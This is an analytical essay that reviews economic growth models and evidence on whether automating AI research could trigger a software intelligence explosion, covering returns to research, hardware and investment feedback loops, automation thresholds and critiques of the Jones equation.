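| Yearly growth in research input behind the old pace | 3.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Further increase needed to double the pace within a year | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |
| Growth rate after each later doubling of software, with full automation and fixed chips | Falls 16% | Rises 15% |

A doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with a return of either 0.8 or 1.25. AI would have had to multiply research input fourfold in the first case and about threefold in the second. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity from existing surveys range from 1.4 to 4 times, which is too imprecise to determine which return is right. After full automation, progress would slow down if the return is 0.8 but keep accelerating if it is 1.25.

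Research input has been growing fast. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. In November, Udinmwen put top spending as high as $23,000 a day. Part of the acceleration may simply come from this extra computing power.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before. Tadepalli estimates that this kind of growth produced more than half of the increase in time horizons, so it probably also produced much of AI's usefulness as a researcher. That contribution would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

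Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A less dramatic reading, based on the apple-picking model, is that AI systems have recently become able to reach a large stock of easy improvements and are now working through it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no strong diminishing returns. The supply therefore does not seem close to running out. But Anthropic's models also became more capable throughout that period, and each new one could reach harder improvements than the last.

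## Can hardware and investment cause an explosion where software alone would fizzle?

By definition, a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips. In practice, AI companies keep buying chips and AI systems can help design better ones, so progress might accelerate even if the return to software research is below one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility as a network of research sectors. Each sector follows its own Jones equation, and advances in one make research in the others more productive. Davidson and Houlden, who built the software-only simulation, wrote the paper with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek.

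### Two sectors that feed each other

The table describes a hypothetical economy with two research sectors, AI software and chips. Each cell is an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of research in one sector when the technology of that sector or the other improves by one per cent.

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software research | +0.8% | +0.3% |
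| Speed of chip research | +0.3% | +0.8% |

The two entries of 0.8 are self-feedback, which combines the help that a better technology gives to its own research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The entries of 0.3 are cross-feedback. Better chips run more AI researchers, and better AI designs better chips. With S for the software level and H for the quality of chips, the equations are

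dS/dt = k · S^0.8 · H^0.3

dH/dt = k · S^0.3 · H^0.8

If chips stop improving, software's growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.2), so each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last and progress fizzles. The same happens to chips if software stands still. But if both improve at the same pace, the exponents add up to 1.1, so the growth rate of each is proportional to its level raised to the power 0.1, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last.

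Adding up a row works here because the table is symmetrical. For other tables, the general test uses the dominant eigenvalue, which a reader can find by repeatedly applying the table to percentage improvements. In the first column, a one per cent improvement in software alone leads to improvements of 0.8 per cent in software and 0.3 per cent in chips. The reader then applies the table to those two numbers and repeats the process with each new result.

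| Round | Software | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

Software's number falls at first because its self-feedback is below one. After a few rounds, the response from chips has caught up, and both numbers grow by ten per cent a round. This constant factor of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth eventually accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds one. With a single sector, this test reduces to the condition on one elasticity.

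For two sectors that would each fizzle alone to explode together, the product of their cross-feedbacks must exceed the product of the amounts by which each sector's own feedback falls short of one. Here the cross-feedbacks are both 0.3 and the shortfalls are both 0.2, so the condition holds (0.09 > 0.04). The links need not be equally strong, and cross-feedbacks of 0.9 and 0.05 would also just suffice. But if either link is zero, there can be no explosion, however strong the other link is. Chips that speed up software research are therefore not enough unless software also speeds up chip research or brings in money to buy more chips.

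### The technological loop and the economic loop

Those last two possibilities are different loops. In the technological loop, AI improves both its software and the chips it runs on. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research. The economic loop could operate even if chip designs never improved.

A version of the model that covers the whole economy has four sectors: the production of goods and services, general research, chip research and AI software research. In each, AI does some share f of the tasks that people used to do. Because all four use the same pool of AI labour, the eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, a response to an earlier draft from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, sets it out. With the symbols changed slightly, growth is explosive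 if

f_Y + f_G · r_G / ℓ + f_H · r_H + f_S · r_S > 1

The subscripts stand for production (Y), general research (G), chips (H) and software (S). Each r is the return to research in that sector, and ℓ is labour's share of national income.

The terms come from tracing how much additional AI labour a one per cent rise in the supply of AI labour eventually creates.

- In production, the added labour raises output. Part of the extra output buys machines, which raise output again, and the total comes to f_Y per cent. Spending on chips rises in step.
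- General research makes the economy f_G · r_G per cent more productive. Reinvestment magnifies that gain too, which is why the formula divides it by ℓ.
- Chip research makes each dollar's worth of chips f_H · r_H per cent better.
- Software research lets each chip do f_S · r_S per cent more work.

If these terms add up to more than one per cent, the loop produces more AI labour than went into it. The first two terms form the economic loop, and the last two form the technological loop.

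### How much automation is enough?

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that the economy crosses the threshold when AI does 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Round numbers reproduce this result. The table uses a labour share of 0.6 and returns of 0.32 for the American economy, five for chips and one for AI software.

| Sector | Weight in the sum | Contribution when AI does 13.3% of tasks |
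|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.13 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.66 |
| AI software research | 1 | 0.13 |

Two-thirds of the total comes from chip research. Automating a task in chip research has five times the effect of automating one in production (about ten times, according to the column). The threshold is low mainly because chips have improved so quickly relative to the effort spent on them. Luk objects that the return on that effort may not stay so high, and calculates that a return of two would raise the threshold from 13 to about 22 per cent.

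The return would fall to two only if chip progress slowed. If research effort kept growing by 6.8 per cent a year, doublings of chip density would have to slow to about one every five years. Counting chip researchers differently would not lower the return that far, because Bloom and colleagues' alternative counts imply returns of about 4.6 to 7.2.

The same weights apply when software alone would fizzle. Suppose AI does all AI software research, but the return is 0.8. Software then contributes 0.8 to the sum, and the other three sectors have to contribute 0.2 for it to reach the explosion threshold of 1. The next table shows the share of tasks in those sectors that AI would have to do.

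| Return to software research | If the return to chip research is 5 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 14% |

A modest amount of automation in other sectors could cause an explosion even if software progress alone would fall just short of one. In the paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The column calls this calculation illustrative and notes that it leaves out bottlenecks.

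### Slow at first

Automation has little effect on growth until it nears the threshold for explosive growth. According to the column, AI has to do 8 per cent of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and another five percentage points make growth explosive. The effect is so uneven because each gain in AI labour creates further gains. If each one per cent of additional AI labour eventually creates another half a per cent, the successive rounds add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original gain. If it creates 0.9 per cent, the total is ten times the original gain, and if it creates one per cent, the total has no limit.

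Crossing the threshold does not immediately bring rapid growth either. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy only just above it might take many decades to reach the singularity. In the two-sector example, where the eigenvalue is 1.1, the growth rate rises with the 0.1 power of technology, so the single-sector formula gives a waiting time of 1/(0.1 × g₀). That is about nine years if both technologies start by tripling every year, and 500 years if both start by growing 2 per cent a year, the pace at which American incomes have grown.

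The two sectors may also start at very different speeds. Differentiating software's growth rate in the example gives

d(ln g_S)/dt = 0.3 · g_H − 0.2 · g_S

so software speeds up only while chips are improving at least two-thirds as fast as software is. Suppose software starts by tripling every year and chips by improving 35 per cent a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Software progress then slows for about three and a half years, to a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, and takes nearly eight years to regain its starting pace. Chip progress speeds up throughout. An observer who watched only software during the first three years would conclude that it was fizzling, although the system as a whole was already past the threshold.

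### Why hardware responds slowly

These equations still assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. This is nearly true for software, because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware, where improvements usually take effect only after years of manufacturing and construction.

In October 2026, the chipmaker TSMC announced that it would build another factory for advanced chips in Tainan to meet strong demand, with production to start in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is a wait of at least 14 months, even though the manufacturing process is already known. In the median run of Davidson and Houlden's software-only simulation, progress stops accelerating long before such a factory would make its first chip.

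Money can't remove this delay. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). When supply is fixed in the short run, additional spending mostly raises prices or moves chips from one buyer to another. Cunningham and colleagues note that their version of the economic loop can describe a single company, whose better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Unlike a single company, though, the whole industry can't buy more chips without substantially raising their price.

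The recent growth in computing power is also a poor measure of the economic loop. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If spending on chips had grown only as fast as an economy expanding by 3 per cent a year, and chips had become 35 per cent better for the price each year, computing power would have grown by about 39 per cent a year. Most of the difference comes from investors devoting a larger share of the economy to AI. That share can rise for some years but not indefinitely, whereas the loop in the model depends on output itself growing faster.

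### What could weaken the loops

The 13 per cent threshold depends on tasks combining in Cobb–Douglas form. If tasks are complements instead, the more AI labour there is, the less it influences output. Davidson and colleagues, citing work by Jones and Tonetti, call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it an important feature of the economics of AI.

The dampening can be severe. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At first, one per cent more AI labour raises output by 0.13 per cent. Once AI labour has grown tenfold, the same increase raises output by only about 0.015 per cent, and the sum that had just reached one falls to about 0.11. AI would have to do about 32 per cent of tasks to restore the original effect. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues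 add that nobody has the data to show which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how strongly they would hold progress back.

Several of Luk's objections concern the economic loop. Firms may adopt AI slowly, as they did computers. People may also insist on human company and care, which would cause a Baumol effect across the economy. Luk also asks how the model fits with much lower forecasts, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total productivity by 0.7 per cent over ten years. Timing may explain part of the difference, since an economy below or just above the threshold would show little effect for a decade. But a forecast that low also implies that AI takes over far less work than the simulation assumes.

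AI systems could also become much better at research without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Progress might be fastest on tasks that computers can check automatically, such as optimising code. The software loop could then accelerate while economic output barely changed, and the economic loop would add almost nothing to that acceleration.

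How much hardware and investment add today is unknown. When Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include economic loops, they need five more elasticities. These cover the effect of AI capabilities on output, the effects of training compute and data on capabilities, and the effects on algorithmic progress of computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. In one loop that bypasses algorithms, better AI earns money, which buys larger training runs and more data, and these produce better AI. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

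## Does an equation made for whole economies suit AI research?

All these forecasts, including those that add hardware and investment, rely on a power law with constant exponents. Critics doubt that this power law fits software that improves itself, and some economists doubt that it fits the economy.

### Far outside the data

Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that a software intelligence explosion would increase research input by several orders of magnitude within a few years. They would not be surprised if the equation fitted badly in that case.

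The equation's weakest point is how it treats a sudden, large increase in researchers. For any λ above zero, it lets a large enough workforce immediately raise the pace of progress to any level. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to come before others.

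Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, has proposed fixing this by replacing research input with a CES combination of research input and the software level. The two are treated as complements, so the existing software limits how much researchers can achieve at any moment. Suppose they have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half. A thousandfold increase in research input then only doubles the combination, so the pace of progress at most doubles if λ is one or less. In the original equation, the same increase would make progress 32 times as fast with λ at 0.5.

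This would greatly reduce the initial jump at full automation but need not change what follows. With chips held fixed, AI research labour rises in proportion to software, so the combination of the two does as well. If the rest of the equation keeps its form, the growth rate is still proportional to A^(λ−β), and the threshold stays at r = 1. But the new equation has more unknowns, and the available data can barely determine two.

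The Stockfish records cover roughly an eightfold increase in effort. The number of authors in computer vision grew almost 600-fold in a decade, but only an average rate of software progress is available for that period, so nobody can tell whether the exponents stayed constant. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a 900-fold jump in labour and then increases labour further.

Davidson agrees that extra copies of one system could not keep helping indefinitely, but argues that two unrealistic assumptions in the simulation roughly cancel out. The simulation counts greater ability as additional copies, and it lets additional copies help without limit. Even if no number of average researchers could equal a genius, counting each step up in ability as a fixed multiple of copies still gives the right pace if each step speeds research by the same factor.

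The result then depends on how much each step helps. Davidson's central settings imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. A rough check gave 2.2 times, based on a survey of AI researchers and another forecaster's estimate of how much compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones. The lower figure would reduce the central r from 1.2 to about 0.7 if nothing else changed. The true gap is probably smaller, because the check seems to have assumed that some of the extra compute went into running more or faster copies.

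### Spurts and ceilings

λ and β could also change as software improves. In the growth-spurt example from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing costs of two training processes add up, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI helps to improve only A₂. A one per cent rise in A₂ raises overall efficiency by A₁/(A₁ + A₂) per cent, which is the share of the computation that the second process uses. As that process gets cheaper its share shrinks, and so does the benefit of improving it further.

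The table applies this to a case where the second process starts with 90 per cent of the computation. Research on that process follows the Jones equation, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, so the return is 2. The last column shows what would happen if AI could improve both processes equally.

| Overall efficiency, relative to the start | Share of computation AI can improve | Pace of progress, relative to the start | Pace if AI could improve both processes |
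|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 9.1 | 9% | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Progress accelerates until software efficiency reaches 2.5 times its starting level, then slows, and efficiency never reaches ten times that level. The first doubling, seen alone, would look just like an explosion.

Progress also comes in spurts where there is a low limit on improvement. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 per cent efficiency, better ones can at most double it, whereas some other algorithms have improved by several factors of ten. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

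They also report a METR experiment from July 2026 in which gains ran out quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each one per cent of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, and stronger models have appeared since.

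*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a return that rises and then falls. This return is the ratio of how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity to how much harder that gain makes further progress. The ratio equals r if ability is measured by the logarithm of the software level. It rises at first because a growing share of AI's contributions survives testing and reaches the next system. It falls later because research gets harder without limit as ability approaches a ceiling.

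Burtsev places artificial general intelligence halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The table gives the time to reach each for different strengths of feedback, with the peak value of r calculated from Burtsev's formula.

| Peak r | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
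| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, so these results are not forecasts. They do show that feedback can bring superintelligence much sooner even if r rises above the threshold of one only briefly or never. When r peaks at 0.18, progress never comes close to sustaining itself, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. It arrives 71 years sooner when r peaks at 1.06, although r is above one only briefly.

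A ceiling may apply only to one approach to AI. Burtsev notes that a new architecture or training method could raise it and start another spurt. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limits of software to lie just above the first fully automated systems, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. It also argues that an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early, because r will have had less time to fall. Chip density doubled about twenty times at a steady percentage rate, so constant exponents can be a good approximation for a long time. Whether AI software will resemble chips or the two-process example depends on whether AI can improve every part that matters.

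### One number for all of software

In the equation, A covers training methods, data, running costs, speed of thought and new abilities. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected to combining so many things in one variable. The reader added that an insight that works at one scale of computing may fail at ten or a hundred times that scale.

Data is the hardest thing to fit into the equation. Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from using up an existing stock of text, including the internet and most books, and doubted that adding researchers could turn up more. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, past growth in A is a poor guide to what better algorithms alone could achieve.

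Davidson calls the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to make their own data, for example by building virtual environments and carrying out tasks for later systems to learn from. Davidson doubts they would have a data source as convenient as the internet. But internet text is badly suited to teaching practical work, and abundant AI labour might produce much better data.

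A single number can also make feedback look too weak. Cunningham and colleagues use separate equations for training efficiency and running efficiency. When models are cheaper to run, more AI labour is available for research on training, and better-trained models find cheaper ways to run models. As with software and chips, two kinds of progress that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. The NanoGPT result suggests that this loop is weak at present, since spending more on AI labour soon stopped producing gains.

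A also doesn't distinguish narrow abilities, useful for finding better algorithms, from broad ones. Suppose each one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by 1.2 per cent, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.2. Suppose also that the effect of better algorithms on broad abilities shrinks by 0.3 per cent for each one per cent rise in A. The growth rate of broad abilities is then proportional to A^(0.2−0.3), or A^(−0.1), so it falls as algorithms improve, even though the algorithms themselves improve faster and faster.

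This could happen if practical work required data that AI systems could not easily get. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slow progress in messier fields. But a system good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost every field. A return above one for algorithms is therefore evidence of faster AI research, but weaker evidence of a sudden change in the wider world.

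### Waiting for training to finish

Forethought expects that the months needed to train each new model would delay an explosion but not prevent it, partly because developers choose how long to train. They weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power and how quickly that price is changing. During an explosion, a model would soon be out of date, so finishing early would be worth far more.

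Developers could also focus on improvements that don't require a long training run. Forethought's examples include better prompts, short rounds of fine-tuning, direct changes to an existing model, and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks).

However, shortening training runs uses up some of the gains from better software. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks. To cut a three-month run to two weeks on the same chips, a developer has to reduce its computation 6.5-fold, which uses up about 2.7 of the nine doublings. Forethought accepts that it might be impossible to keep r above one while making each run shorter than the last.

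Like Li and colleagues, Burtsev finds that a fixed delay slows an explosion without moving the threshold. The effect of a small gain can grow by at most a factor of r per development cycle, however much computing power the developer has. With r at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, one extra doubling of software leads to at most 1.4 extra doublings a year later. With a one-month cycle, the maximum is about nine. A forecast of an explosion within months therefore requires short cycles as well as a return above one.

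### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some economists reject the premise behind a positive β. Bloom and colleagues inferred that premise from productivity and similar measures, not from a count of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines the link from research to ideas and the link from ideas to growth. It counts ideas by patents and uses data on American firms from 1977 to 2021.

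Research spending roughly tripled over the period, but patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. At the start, a firm that spent one per cent more on research typically got 0.26 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 0.48 per cent more. The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. But the part of growth that firms had in common, and that their own patents did not explain, declined after the early 2000s.

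If patents are a fair count of ideas and λ is one, these results suggest a β below one, far below the 3.1 implied by productivity data. But β need not be zero, because percentage growth can slow even while each researcher finds more ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not necessarily mean an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas.

If β were below one and λ were one, the return would be above one, but only when measured in patents. Nobody knows how many more AI researchers could run on the same chips if the stock of patents doubled.

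Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues can match any history by choosing a different β for each industry and period. For AI forecasters, the more serious problem is a β that changes over time, because they assume that a value estimated today will still hold after many more doublings. Variation across industries is not a problem for them, since they need a value for AI anyway.

Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, also find that American firms produce new knowledge faster when the stock of knowledge is larger, which again implies a β below one. After accounting for knowledge and research labour, they still find that research productivity fell from year to year, which would appear as a falling θ in the Jones equation.

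AI systems that make ten years of discoveries in one year would face ten years' worth of added difficulty if research becomes less productive as knowledge grows, but only one year's worth if it becomes less productive with the passage of time. In the second case, attributing the whole decline in research productivity to β would make an explosion look less likely than it is.

An essay in Asterisk blames markets for the slowdown. If plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them, crop yields would stagnate, and an economist who looked only at yields would conclude that plant breeding had become less productive. The essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms now struggle to catch up with the leaders in their industries.

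On this account, the β for the American economy is too high because it includes failures to use good ideas. Estimates for AI software would change little, because they mostly compare the computation needed for a given result. An AI company can also use its own discoveries without persuading anyone to buy them. The account matters more for the economic loop. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group questions whether large numbers of AI researchers would be enough to revive growth if scarce ideas are not the main constraint.

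Schweizer Monat presents another explanation, that ideas become obsolete faster. American drug companies have received four times as many patents a year as in 1985, but the number of new medicines has risen by only 60 per cent. Obsolescence adds a loss to the growth equation:

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β) − δ

Here δ is the share of useful knowledge that becomes obsolete each year, and including it leaves β unchanged. If r is above one, progress still accelerates, provided it starts fast enough to outweigh the loss. If r is below one, software stops improving at a finite level instead of continuing to improve more and more slowly. Some AI methods become obsolete because they fail on larger training runs, and this kind of loss might shrink if the stock of chips stopped growing.

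The growth models of Peter Howitt and Pietro Peretto spread researchers over more and more products and set β to zero within each product. The implications for AI depend on how a developer used its new researchers. If they all worked on one system, progress would accelerate as their number grew, with no threshold to pass first. If the number of separate projects grew as fast as the workforce, each project would progress at a constant rate.

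Bloom and colleagues' results for individual technologies are evidence against a β of zero, especially the result for chip density, because chip density depends much less on markets than productivity does. Clancy's review also supports this conclusion. Estimates published by the OECD show research productivity falling by 5.2 per cent a year in Germany and 23.8 per cent a year in China.

Those two rates are too far apart for β to be the only cause, because both countries can draw on much the same stock of ideas. Duplicated work may explain part of the difference if China's research workforce grew much faster, because workforce growth lowers measured research productivity whenever λ is below one, even if β is zero. The case for a positive β is good, but its economy-wide value is too uncertain to help forecasters much with AI.

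### Do the formulas dress up guesses?

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that it was far more elaborate than its evidence justified. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might raise efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300 or three million. Half of the inputs to the estimated initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies. The reader feared that people who did not study the paper closely would treat its equations and simulations as evidence in themselves.

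Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Davidson added that without explicit calculations, readers could not see what the guesses implied or replace them with their own. Davidson conceded that the estimate of software's limits was especially weak and that a much wider range would be reasonable, and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of showing how big an explosion would be.

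The discussion showed one use of explicit assumptions. A third reader noticed that the authors had incorrectly added up their estimates of possible gains beyond human learning, and questioned their upper limit of ten orders of magnitude. Davidson reran the simulation with a limit of 16. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of making 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent. The probability of the most extreme outcomes therefore depends heavily on a guess about the upper limit.

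The complaint is stronger against the headline chance of three years of progress happening in one, because that figure comes mostly from the range the authors assumed for the initial speed-up. The simulation shows what follows from that judgement but adds no evidence for it.

### Keeping the equation and testing it

The best argument for the Jones equation is that it works as a local approximation. The growth rate of software depends in some unknown way on research input and the existing software level. Over a short enough range, almost any smooth relationship is close to a plane on logarithmic scales, and the Jones equation describes that plane, with slopes λ and −β. It can therefore be useful for the next few doublings even if it is wrong about the next thirty, as long as forecasters keep re-estimating the slopes.

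Cunningham and colleagues take this approach. They think the most important empirical task is arguably to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, track it over time and extrapolate when it might cross 1. More realistic equations would need more data to estimate.

Ho and Whitfill think that little more can be learned from theory and existing statistics, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would change data and algorithms separately, holding the other fixed, to measure how much each contributes to software progress. If better data explained most of that progress, they might consider an explosion less likely, though not impossible, because AI systems can also filter data and create new problems to learn from.

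They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they produce. This would show directly how much a shortage of chips slows research. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment that also varies labour, and note that replacing human labour with AI labour could reduce the cost.

A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose a manager expects 30 per cent more progress from doubling either input alone. If the inputs combine in Cobb–Douglas form, doubling both should give 69 per cent more, because 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. A higher answer would suggest that the inputs are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes. The answers would only be opinions, although the managers do have experience deciding how much of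 each input to use.

Finally, Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this, but only with small models. Very few organisations can afford to test it at the scale of the leading models.
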